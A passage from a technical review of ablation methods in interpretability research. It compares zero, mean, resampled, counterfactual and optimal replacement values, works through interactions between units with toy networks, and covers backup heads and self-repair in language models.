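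*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Training with dropout would make it more neutral, because dropout sets units to zero during training. However, Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network and encourages units to duplicate one another, which makes the network harder to analyse.

Resampling disturbs the network less when the inputs are similar. It did relatively little damage in one of Li and Janson's tasks, where every prompt has the same sentence structure and the model has to complete a year, so a value from another prompt usually comes from the same kind of word. It did much more damage in another task, which mixes several sentence structures, so the activation at a verb may be replaced by one from a name.

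Counterfactual ablation is activation patching with a matched prompt. This prompt differs from the original only in the relevant detail, such as the names, so the replacement usually disturbs the network less. But an experimenter has to construct suitable pairs for each task, and some tasks don't allow it, as when adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position. The matched prompt also shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement may still carry useful information about the input.

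### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask for the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component, with the rest of the model unchanged and the replacement statistically independent of the input. If g(c) is the expected loss when the constant c replaces the activation, then zero ablation gives g(0) and mean ablation gives g at the mean. Resampling draws c at random, independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the values it draws. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, so no replacement drawn independently of the input can do better than the best constant. The argument doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input.

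The saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1), and the threshold network, y = ReLU(a+b−1), show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Suppose x is 0 or 1 equally often, a and b both equal x, and each network should output x. The table gives the average squared error after replacing a.

| Replacement for a | Threshold network | Saturating network |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.5 | 0 |
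| mean (0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| resampled (0 or 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| optimal constant | 0 (c = 1) | 0 (c = 0) |

Mean ablation causes less error than zeroing in the threshold network but more in the saturating network, so neither method is always less damaging. The resampling error is the average of the errors for the constants 0 and 1. The optimal constant gives no error in either network, because b already provides everything that a does.

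The mean is the best constant replacement if the loss is the squared change in the output and the output is linear in the activation, with a slope that is independent of the activation. Real networks are nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice. There is no general formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The constant they find may still give a loss above the true minimum, which makes the score too high.

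The loss here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the intact and ablated models, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Ablation can therefore never improve the score. A unit that only adds noise to the predictions also counts as important, even if the answers would be just as accurate without it.

### How much difference the constant makes

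Li and Janson tested the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on a task with two names. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "John". They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with random ones.

| Replacement | Average score | Median ratio of optimal score to this score | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
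|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the best constant avoided almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing. Li and Janson attribute all of the avoidable damage to spoofing. That is a rather broad use of the word, since it would include the drop of 1 from zeroing the constant unit described at the start of this section. Zeroing that unit only removes a constant that the later layers depend on, without giving them false information about the input.

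The optimal scores are also closest to the counterfactual ranking, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier measures. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the components' true importance, so the scores can't be tested against it. On average, counterfactual ablation still gave scores over eight times as high as the optimal constant did. Li and Janson regard this as further evidence of spoofing, since counterfactual ablation removes less information. Because the median ratio is 88.9%, most of the gap must come from fewer than half of the components.

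Li and Janson ablated whole heads and blocks, whose outputs are vectors, and fitted a separate constant vector for most positions in the text. A single hidden unit has only one number to adjust at each position, so optimal ablation may have a smaller advantage over mean ablation.

The choice of replacement also affects where researchers locate a piece of knowledge. In causal tracing, they corrupt the subject of a factual prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore some of the original activations and see how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. Usually they corrupt the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors. Li and Janson instead replaced those vectors with a constant fitted on 60% of their prompts, and used the rest to compare the two methods in GPT-2 XL. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability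 with noise, while restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant. The average recovery for groups of five centred on layers 15 to 23 was 7.0% with noise and only 1.7% with the constant, so the important layers stood out more clearly with the constant. The constant also removed the subject more thoroughly, lowering the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% in the intact model to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% for noise.

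Li and Janson also searched for circuits, keeping a small set of connections and ablating all the others. When they kept 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections, the best circuit for the names task had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. This suggests that small circuits can reproduce more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods indicated. But the search adjusted the constants and the circuit together, so the constants may account for some of the improvement by making the circuit work better than it would inside the intact model.

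*MIB (2025)*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used attribution patching to find circuits with counterfactual, mean and optimal replacements. The counterfactual version did better than the optimal one, in one case scoring 0.03 against 0.30 on a measure where lower is better. However, the benchmark also evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which probably favoured those found using counterfactual replacements. The paper adds that exact optimal ablation takes too long to compute for large models.

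### What a low minimum leaves open

A high optimal score is strong evidence that a unit's variation matters, provided that the search has come close to the best constant. If even that constant does a lot of damage, the rest of the network cannot make up for the loss without changing its weights. A low score shows that some constant can replace the unit's output with little damage, but the intact network may still use the unit.

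In the threshold network, setting a to 1 cancels the bias of −1, so the output becomes ReLU(1+b−1) = b. The intact network requires a and b to be active together. Choosing the constant has in effect adjusted a bias, producing a slightly different network in which b is enough. This is close to a very limited form of retraining, so a low optimal score is better evidence of whether the network could do without the unit than of how it currently works.

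Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But networks often have spare capacity. Bullinaria's reading network, for instance, had about ten times as many hidden units as it needed.

The score also depends on which inputs the experimenter uses. Suppose a unit activates at 3 on English text and 0 on French. On an English-only test set its activation is constant, so the mean, resampled and optimal replacements all equal 3 and the deletion effect is zero. The network may still need the unit to write in the correct language. Zeroing the unit would probably reveal this, although part of the effect could again be disturbance.

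### Conflicting results for mean and zero

When Morcos and colleagues removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, clamping the channels to zero hurt performance significantly less than clamping them to their means. This contradicts mean ablation's reputation as the gentler method, and it happened even though they calculated a separate mean for every element of each channel. They also warned that a value far outside a unit's normal range would probably cause a drastic loss of performance.

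The paper doesn't explain why mean ablation did more damage than zeroing, but ReLU may be part of the reason. Suppose a unit is silent on 90% of inputs and has an activation of 5 on the rest. Its mean is 0.5, which it never takes. Zeroing the unit changes nothing on the 90% of inputs where it is already silent, whereas mean ablation changes its activation on every input. Most of these changes are small, but they could add up when the experimenter clamps hundreds of channels at once.

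Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values for neurons inside the attention layers of transformers. Besides zero and the mean, they tried each neuron's most common value, which they call its peak. When they replaced a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. The order was the same in another language model, OPT 1.3B, although the gap between the mean and zero was smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons.

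In an image classifier, the three replacements did about equally well. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero gave the lowest accuracy of the three with half the neurons removed and the highest with 90% removed. Most of the neurons had activations centred near zero, so the three values were usually close together. This makes the conflict with Morcos and colleagues less surprising, because a ReLU channel cannot be negative and its mean is therefore above zero unless it always outputs zero.

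Resampling was usually much worse than the constants. Mistral's accuracy was between 17.9% and 27.0% when half the neurons were resampled. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which is a harsher test than using another example of the same task, so these figures aren't good evidence against resampling in general.

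Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models (2026)* found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zeroing in models that score language models' answers. *Beyond Importance (2026)*, which studied factual recall in GPT-2 Small, calls the mean the gentler replacement. It found that the first MLP block ranked highest with zero, mean and swapped values, although the size of the effects differed.

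Broad comparisons between groups of neurons also seem fairly robust to the choice of replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models (2026)* removed the neurons most important to each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing a domain's own neurons lowered its accuracy more than removing another domain's, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a counterfactual value. Finer rankings depend more on the replacement. In *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)*, attention heads were ranked by ablating them one at a time, and the ranking's quality score ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

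The choice of replacement value matters most when an experimenter replaces nearly all of a model's components. *Through the Looking Glass (2026)* removed a circuit from a model, and the results for zero, mean and resampled values were within seven percentage points of one another. It then kept the circuit and replaced everything else, and the model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. With so many components replaced, the score probably depends more on the disturbance than on the circuit.

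### Twelve neurons that looked specific

Two replacement values can lead to opposite conclusions about what the same group of neurons does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten questions about capital cities. Each question offered two options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and the model had to answer with a letter. Yavuz measured the logit margin and replaced the neurons' values only at the last token of the prompt.

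Yavuz first zeroed every MLP neuron in layers 14 and 21, one at a time, then chose twelve: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a first-order estimate. Zeroing all twelve together lowered the margin by 27%. Zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect, so the group passed the usual control.

It also passed several other checks. Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The sum of the neurons' separate effects explained about 99% of the variation in the subsets' effects, and no pair interacted by more than the chosen threshold. The subsets' effects kept nearly the same order when Yavuz rephrased the questions, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the original group still lowered the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons raised it by about 1%. Selecting neurons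 again on the new questions gave the same additive pattern.

When Yavuz replaced the twelve neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The effect was about 0% if the other question had the same correct letter and about 1%, toward a larger margin, if it had the other letter. Using the mean over other questions also had an effect of about 0%. The earlier results therefore may not mean that these neurons help the model retrieve the right capital.

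The neurons' activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, while the median deviation from a neuron's mean on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing therefore typically moved a neuron about twenty times as far from its mean as changing the question did. These neurons closely resemble the unit with a constant activation of 2.5, which has an effect of 1 under zeroing and none under mean replacement. The answer depended on the signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained anything specific to Paris or any other city.

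The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, and again on all ten new questions. In hindsight, this successful check was a warning, because we wouldn't expect a neuron with information about one city to matter most for every other city. A constant signal also transfers between questions, so good transfer isn't evidence that a group carries information about a particular answer.

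Selecting neurons by zeroing them may also have favoured those with large, constant activations, because zeroing such a neuron makes a large change even if its activation doesn't vary between questions. The replacement values came from questions of the same kind, so using them could not reveal information that all the questions shared. For example, the neurons might help the model answer with a letter. Replacement values from a different kind of prompt could test this.

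The experiment is small, with one model of 0.6 billion parameters, twenty questions, two layers and one random control group per question. Yavuz also changed the analysis after a pilot. No subset lowered the margin by half, the original threshold for a large effect, so Yavuz replaced that threshold with fractions of the whole group's effect. The pilot's mean ablation had averaged over the questions under test, including the one being answered, so Yavuz switched to a separate set of questions and added the resampling test. These changes are reasonable, but they make the study more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step reasoning questions, substituting values from other questions did substantial damage.

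## Why do single-unit scores fail when units interact?

A network with n hidden units has 2^n possible sets of removed units, and single-unit scores cover only n of them. If a unit's effect depends on which other units are present, removing the other sets would give information that these scores leave out.

Write Δ(M) for the fall in the output when an experimenter ablates every unit in the set M at once and leaves the rest to run as usual. The effect of removing nothing is zero. For two units i and j, the pairwise interaction is

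I(i,j) = Δ(ij) − Δ(i) − Δ(j).

To measure the interaction between two units, take the drop in output from removing both and subtract the drops from removing each alone. At x = 1, where a = b = 1, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1). Both single scores are zero, even though removing both units eliminates the output. For the threshold network, y = ReLU(a+b−1), it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Removing either unit eliminates the output, so adding the single scores counts the same loss twice.

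The definition can also be written as [Δ(ij) − Δ(j)] − Δ(i), which is how much i's effect grows once j is gone. In the saturating network, deleting a has no effect while b is present and an effect of 1 once b is gone. In the threshold network, deleting a has an effect of 1 while b is present and no effect once b is gone.

### Three units and more

With three units, the pairs may not tell the whole story either. The general interaction of a set T adds and subtracts the effects of all its subsets A:

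I(T) = Σ_(A⊆T) (−1)^(|T|−|A|)·Δ(A),

where |T| is the number of units in T. For three units this gives

I(abc) = Δ(abc) − Δ(ab) − Δ(ac) − Δ(bc) + Δ(a) + Δ(b) + Δ(c).

This formula is called a Möbius transform, and it is invertible. The joint effect of removing any set of units is the sum of the interactions of all its nonempty subsets, where the "interaction" of a single unit is its deletion effect. The table applies the formula to three networks, each with three units, whose output is 1 when enough units are active and 0 otherwise.

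| Active units needed | Δ, one unit | Δ, two units | Δ, all three | I, each pair | I, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| any two | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

When any one of three units is enough, every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, so an experimenter who tested all the pairs would still conclude that none of the units matters. The sign is also less informative at the third order, where it is +1 both for three duplicates and for three units that all need one another. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a related problem in networks that classify particle jets, where strong pairwise links among three components can come from one irreducible three-way effect or from three unrelated pairwise ones.

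### Interactions in a trained model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same decomposition for activation patching. They measured interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use that information to make the model less likely to choose the repeated name. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had a negative interaction, between −0.004 and −0.503 in the logit margin. This is the same pattern as in the threshold network, and it makes sense for heads that work in series, since disrupting both does little more damage than disrupting one.

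Positive interactions occurred too. Deleting one head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the main heads that write the answer were removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) calculated the same pairwise quantity between components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and also found it too large to ignore.

A positive interaction doesn't always mean that two units duplicate each other. GPT-2 Small has a head that pushes towards the wrong name, so deleting it improves the margin by 1.25. If a head it depends on has already been deleted, deleting it improves the margin by only 0.62. The interaction is −0.62 − (−1.25) = +0.63, even though the two heads work in series. The simple reading of the sign therefore works only when both units help with the task.

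Interactions also explain why removing a unit and adding it back can give very different scores. Adding a to an empty saturating network raises the output by 1, but removing it from the full network doesn't change the output. In the threshold network, the reverse is true. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one head raised the margin by 2.575, more than any other head, when they put its normal activation into a run on a contrasting prompt. When they instead put its contrasting activation into a normal run, the margin fell by only 0.294.

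Across all the heads, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs to 0.10 on a task about years in GPT-2 XL. Neither score is reliable by itself. Ranking heads by what they add left out most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because the contrasting prompt has no repeated name to detect.

The size of an interaction depends on how far the ablation moves the units and on how nonlinear the later layers are. In a smooth network, the interaction between two zero-ablated units equals −h_i·h_j times the average of the mixed second derivative ∂²y/∂h_i∂h_j over all partial removals of the two. If the later layers were linear, this derivative would be zero, and so would the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a similar formula for one component and everything that bypasses it.

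The formula explains why the verb task, whose prompts differ in a single word, gave almost identical rankings in both directions. It also gives a reason to be careful with methods tested only on artificial transformers. Of 129 small transformers that researchers compiled from written programs as test cases, 99 showed no interaction between a component and its bypass.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

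Gong, Lu and colleagues prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that combining several measurements of each unit in the intact network can fail completely to find hidden units like a and b. A dormant backup and a unit that never matters can have the same activation, derivative and deletion effect, in which case any score calculated from these is the same for both units.

The proof is a single example. Suppose a main unit q, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n all have an activation of 1, and the output is

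y = q + (1 − q)·b.

The output is 1. Its slope with respect to b is 1 − q = 0, and its slope with respect to n is also 0 because n doesn't appear in the formula. Deleting either b or n alone leaves y = 1. All three measurements agree. Removing q changes the output to b, which is still 1, so the backup has replaced q perfectly. Deleting b as well lowers the output to 0, while deleting n instead leaves it at 1.

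In this example, an experimenter could still tell the units apart by their outgoing weights, since n has none. A slightly larger example removes that difference by adding a third unit, n = ReLU(x), to the saturating network, along with the terms ReLU(n+1) − ReLU(n) − 1, which always sum to zero because n is never negative. At x = 1, units b and n both have an activation of 1, two outgoing weights of 1, a derivative of 0, a deletion effect of 0 and the same contribution utility. But after a is removed, deleting b has an effect of 1, while deleting n still has none.

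The proposition shows what can happen but not how often, and it requires a backup that is perfectly dormant on every tested input. In the saturating network, removing b changes the output at x = 0.5, where a alone is not enough. Testing more varied inputs can therefore expose some backups, though an experimenter cannot know in advance which inputs will work.

### The effect of a unit once others are gone

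The obvious remedy is to remove a suspected main set S first and then measure each remaining unit u. The conditional deletion effect is

Δ(u | S) = Δ(S and u) − Δ(S).

Gong and colleagues show exactly how this is related to the interactions:

Δ(u | S) = Σ_(R⊆S) I(R and u).

Both joint effects can be written as sums of interactions. Subtracting one from the other cancels every interaction that doesn't involve u and leaves those that combine u with some part R of S, including the empty part. The empty part contributes u's ordinary deletion effect, so the change in u's effect when S is removed is the sum of all u's interactions with S, from pairs up to the largest group.

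If S consists of units a and b, the effect of removing c after them is I(c) + I(ac) + I(bc) + I(abc). When any one of the three units is enough to preserve the output, this sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the conditional test detects a dependence that no single or pairwise test could.

The conditional test saves a lot of computation. To score 1,000 candidates against a main set S of 10 units, it needs about 2,000 runs per input: one per candidate with S present, one per candidate with S removed, and two shared reference runs. Testing every candidate with every member of S takes 10,000 joint runs and still leaves out higher-order interactions. Calculating every interaction separately would take about a million runs.

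The test gives only the sum, so interactions can cancel. When the network needs any two of its three units, the effect of c after the removal of a and b is 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Removing a and b has already reduced the output to zero, so removing c changes nothing. If the experimenter had removed only a, removing c would have reduced the output by 1. The test can therefore miss a unit's importance if the main set S is too large or too small, and the method depends on the experimenter choosing S sensibly.

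Gong and colleagues rank units by the growth in the squared size of each unit's effect on the logits, which can also hide a change of sign. If a unit's effect on a single output goes from −1 to +1, it has changed by 2, but its squared size is still 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a head that behaves roughly this way. Removing the main answer-writing heads changed its deletion effect on the margin from −0.36 to +0.24, which reversed its role while making its effect smaller.

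The ranking nevertheless recovered most of the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Removing those backups together with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

In the second study, Yavuz again measured every subset of twelve neurons, this time on two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire inspired the study. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a much larger Qwen model, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration doesn't show whether the change required removing all 18 neurons, or whether removing other neurons could have produced it.

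One of Yavuz's questions is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the main character, Simba (the "bridge"), and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz replaced neurons' activations at the last token with their values from a question whose answer is the bridge. An answer "flips" when the bridge's logit becomes higher than the right answer's.

For each question, Yavuz chose six neurons by measured effect and six by a first-order estimate. The method was much the same as in the study of capital cities, except that Yavuz measured only the 300 neurons with the largest estimates. Replacing all twelve flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Replacing twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer.

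Flipping the answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that flipped it contained a median of four neurons in Qwen and two in the other models. In seven cases across Llama and Gemma, one neuron was enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models.

Yavuz also looked for pairs of non-overlapping neuron subsets in which either subset alone could flip the answer. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

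These subsets are not redundant, because changing either one is enough to flip the network's answer from right to wrong. If we count a flip as a loss of 1, changing either subset alone has an effect of 1, and so does changing both together. The interaction is therefore 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, as in the threshold network.

Disjoint flipping subsets can also exist without any interaction in the logits. Suppose removing each of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the effects add up. If the margin is 3, removing any four neurons flips the answer, and the twelve can be split into three disjoint sets of four. If the margin is 7, a flip requires removing eight neurons, so any two flipping subsets must overlap.

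Across the three models, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the arithmetic gives good reason to expect disjoint subsets more often when the margin is small.

The effects on the margin were fairly close to additive. The sum of the single effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets, though the fitted slopes were 0.78 to 0.83, so a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, which was at least 5% of the full group's effect.

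These two results are compatible, because many small interactions can add up. If each of the 12 neurons has an effect of 1 and each of the 66 pairs has an interaction of −0.03, the full effect is 12 − 1.98 = 10.02. That is about a sixth less than the sum of the individual effects, although every pair is far below the 5% threshold of 0.5. The numerical precision, with errors of up to 0.5 logits, was also too low to measure small interactions.

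The near-additivity applies only to neurons selected in this way, and both selection criteria favour neurons with large individual effects. Two neurons like a and b in the saturating network would have scored zero on both criteria, so neither would have been selected. Yavuz acknowledges that the procedure may miss neurons that matter only in combination. The result therefore suggests that large individual effects mostly add up, but it provides little evidence about how many hidden pairs a model contains.

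The groups at least seemed tied to their questions, unlike the twelve neurons in the first study. On other two-step questions, the same neurons had between 5% and 12% of their original median effect. But values from other two-step questions also did damage, so part of the effect was general disruption rather than the insertion of "Simba".

### When less than the sum is not redundancy

One study of a biological model shows how easy it is to read the sign of an interaction backwards. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer whose input tokens are the genes active in a cell. The units were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a layer's activations as a longer list of values, most of them zero. For each of eight triplets of features, Kendiukhov removed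 the features singly and in every combination, and measured how features in the last layer changed across 200 cells.

The study reports a redundancy ratio, the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. It averaged 0.59 for seven triplets of features with related biological labels and was 0.56 for one mixed triplet. The paper also gives a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs from earlier work. However, the companion paper it cites, Kendiukhov (2026), *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, lists removing two features at once among the things it did not explore. The pairs within the eight triplets do give similar ratios, between 0.72 and 0.78.

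Kendiukhov interprets ratios below 1 as redundancy, and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once. The two small networks suggest the opposite interpretation. In the threshold network, which needs both units, the ratio is 1/(1+1) = 0.5. In the saturating network at x = 0.6, where either unit can partly replace the other, deleting one has an effect of 0.4 and deleting both has an effect of 1, so the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. At x = 1 the separate effects are zero and the ratio is infinite. The joint effect of removing units is therefore larger than the sum of their separate effects when they duplicate each other, and smaller when they need each other. Of the 5,000 effects that Kendiukhov classified, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and only 7 were larger, which looks more like dependence than duplication.

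Dependence is also plausible because the features in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11. An early feature may affect the output through a later one, in which case removing both interrupts the same route twice. Kendiukhov describes such a chain in the companion paper. Removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduces a DNA-damage feature in layer 5, and removing either one reduces a cell-division feature in layer 17.

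The ratio may not measure interaction. Kendiukhov calculates it from Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The companion paper's procedure tracks the mean and variance of the change, which suggests that d uses the change's standard deviation. Suppose removing either of two features lowers a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two changes vary independently from cell to cell. If the effects add, removing both features lowers the target by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of √2. Cohen's d is then 1.41, while the separate values sum to 2, so the ratio is 0.71. For three such features, it is 0.58.

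These are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. The match could be a coincidence, since changes caused by related features probably rise and fall together, and the papers don't fully specify the standard deviation. Recomputing the ratios from the raw changes would settle whether it is. Until then, the ratios are weak evidence for an interaction of either sign.

### Choosing which groups to remove

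Yavuz could test every subset of 12 units because there are only 4,096. Twenty units have about a million subsets, thirty have about a billion, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2×10^43. Testing only pairs reduces the number, but GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons still form about 680 million pairs, and they form about 8 trillion triplets. For anything larger than a small group, the experimenter has to choose which sets to test, and each way of choosing can miss different interactions.

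**Greedy removal** uses the effects measured so far to decide what to remove next. In the crudest version, an experimenter scores all the units once and deletes the lowest scorers together. This deletes both a and b from the saturating network and destroys the output. Measuring again after every deletion prevents that, because b's score rises to 1 once a is gone. This leaves a smaller network that works, but which of the two units survives depends only on the order in which the experimenter considers them.

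A greedy search for the most damaging set of units can fail at the first step. If two units are duplicates, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing either. With three duplicates, the single effects are still zero after one has been removed. Stopping after the strongest unit can also miss part of a response that only a joint removal produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* replaced the values of two important neurons in Mistral 7B and tracked nine others that had opposed the model's answer. Four of the nine supported the answer when only the stronger neuron was replaced, and eight did when both were.

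Random removal doesn't depend on single-unit scores, so it can find a pair that those scores miss. If each unit is independently absent from a run with probability p, both units in a given pair are absent with probability p². At p = 0.03, the larger of the two values Kramár and colleagues used in their check for missed components, a given pair is absent in about one run in 1,100, and a given set of three duplicates in about one in 37,000. At p = 0.5, the pair is absent in a quarter of runs and the three duplicates in an eighth, but about half the network is then missing from every run, which may leave no behaviour to measure.

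A common way to analyze the random runs is to fit one number per unit so that the numbers for the removed units add up, as nearly as possible, to the change in the output. At p = 0.5, removing a from the saturating network lowers the output by 0 when b is present and by 1 when it isn't, for an average of 0.5. In the threshold network, removing a lowers the output by 1 when b is present and by 0 when it isn't, which also averages 0.5. The fit correctly shows that a matters in both networks, but it gives two opposite arrangements the same score. Adding a term for each pair of units would distinguish them, but it would require estimating many more numbers.

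**Adversarial removal** searches for the set of units whose removal does the most harm. It is especially useful for checking a circuit, because the usual check ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide effects that cancel. If one outside unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although removing either alone changes the output by 5. A search through many possible circuits may find one that passes only because the units outside it cancel in this way.

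Large cancellations occur in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the margin fell by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit for the names task, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so their interaction with the circuit is −2.52.

In an adversarial check, the experimenter decides which units to keep, and an optimiser searches for the subset of the others whose removal most increases the loss. Trying every subset is impossible, so the optimiser gives each of these units a coefficient between 0 and 1, like Mozer and Smolensky's α, and adjusts the coefficients by gradient ascent on the loss. For the two cancelling units, it would remove whichever one increases the loss. Removing random subsets would expose the same problem in half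 the runs, but would be much less likely to find a damaging combination of twenty units.

This search can also fail because it follows the slope. In the saturating network at x = 1, the slope with respect to both coefficients is zero when both units are intact, so a search that starts there never moves. If both coefficients start at 0.4, their sum is below the bend, the slope points towards removal, and the search finds the joint effect. Using several random starting points therefore makes the check stronger, but the search can still miss a damaging set. For small networks, the verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used can prove that no such set exists.

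An adversary can also be too strong if it chooses a different set of units to remove for each input, because it can then exploit small accidental effects and make even a good circuit fail. Requiring it to choose one set for a whole batch limits this. The set may also include units that contribute nothing to the damage, so the experimenter still has to put them back one at a time to see which ones matter.

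## Does the rest of the network compensate for a removed unit?

When an experimenter deletes unit a from the saturating network at x = 1, the output stays the same because unit b's activation, which is 1 before and after the deletion, is enough to produce it. In a deeper network, the units after the deletion receive different inputs and may change their own outputs. If those changes preserve part of the network's behaviour, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair makes deletion scores hard to interpret, because they measure only what remains of a unit's effect after later units have responded. A unit that contributes a lot to the network's behaviour can therefore have a small deletion effect.

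### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that several of the experiments above used. The model chooses between two names, and the right answer is the one that appears only once in the prompt. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour back from the output to find the attention heads that produce it. They replaced each head's output with the one it would have had on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. For three heads, called name movers, this lowered the margin sharply. Name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative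 name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may protect the model from being confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with means, to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The margin fell by only 5%. They searched again for direct effects in the damaged model, picked the eight heads with the largest influence, and named them backup name movers.

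The eight heads behaved differently from one another before the removal. Four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behaved after one particular removal, and the researchers chose the cut-off at eight.

Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit of 26 heads with the full model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit is complete, both should respond in the same way. They responded similarly when the removed heads were random or all of one type, but a greedy search found sets whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin. So even with the backups included, the circuit couldn't be used to reliably predict how the model would behave with heads removed.

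Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backup behaviour, since disabling random parts of a model during training favours spreading its computation across many parts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one entire attention or MLP layer at the last token, using replacement values from 15 other prompts.

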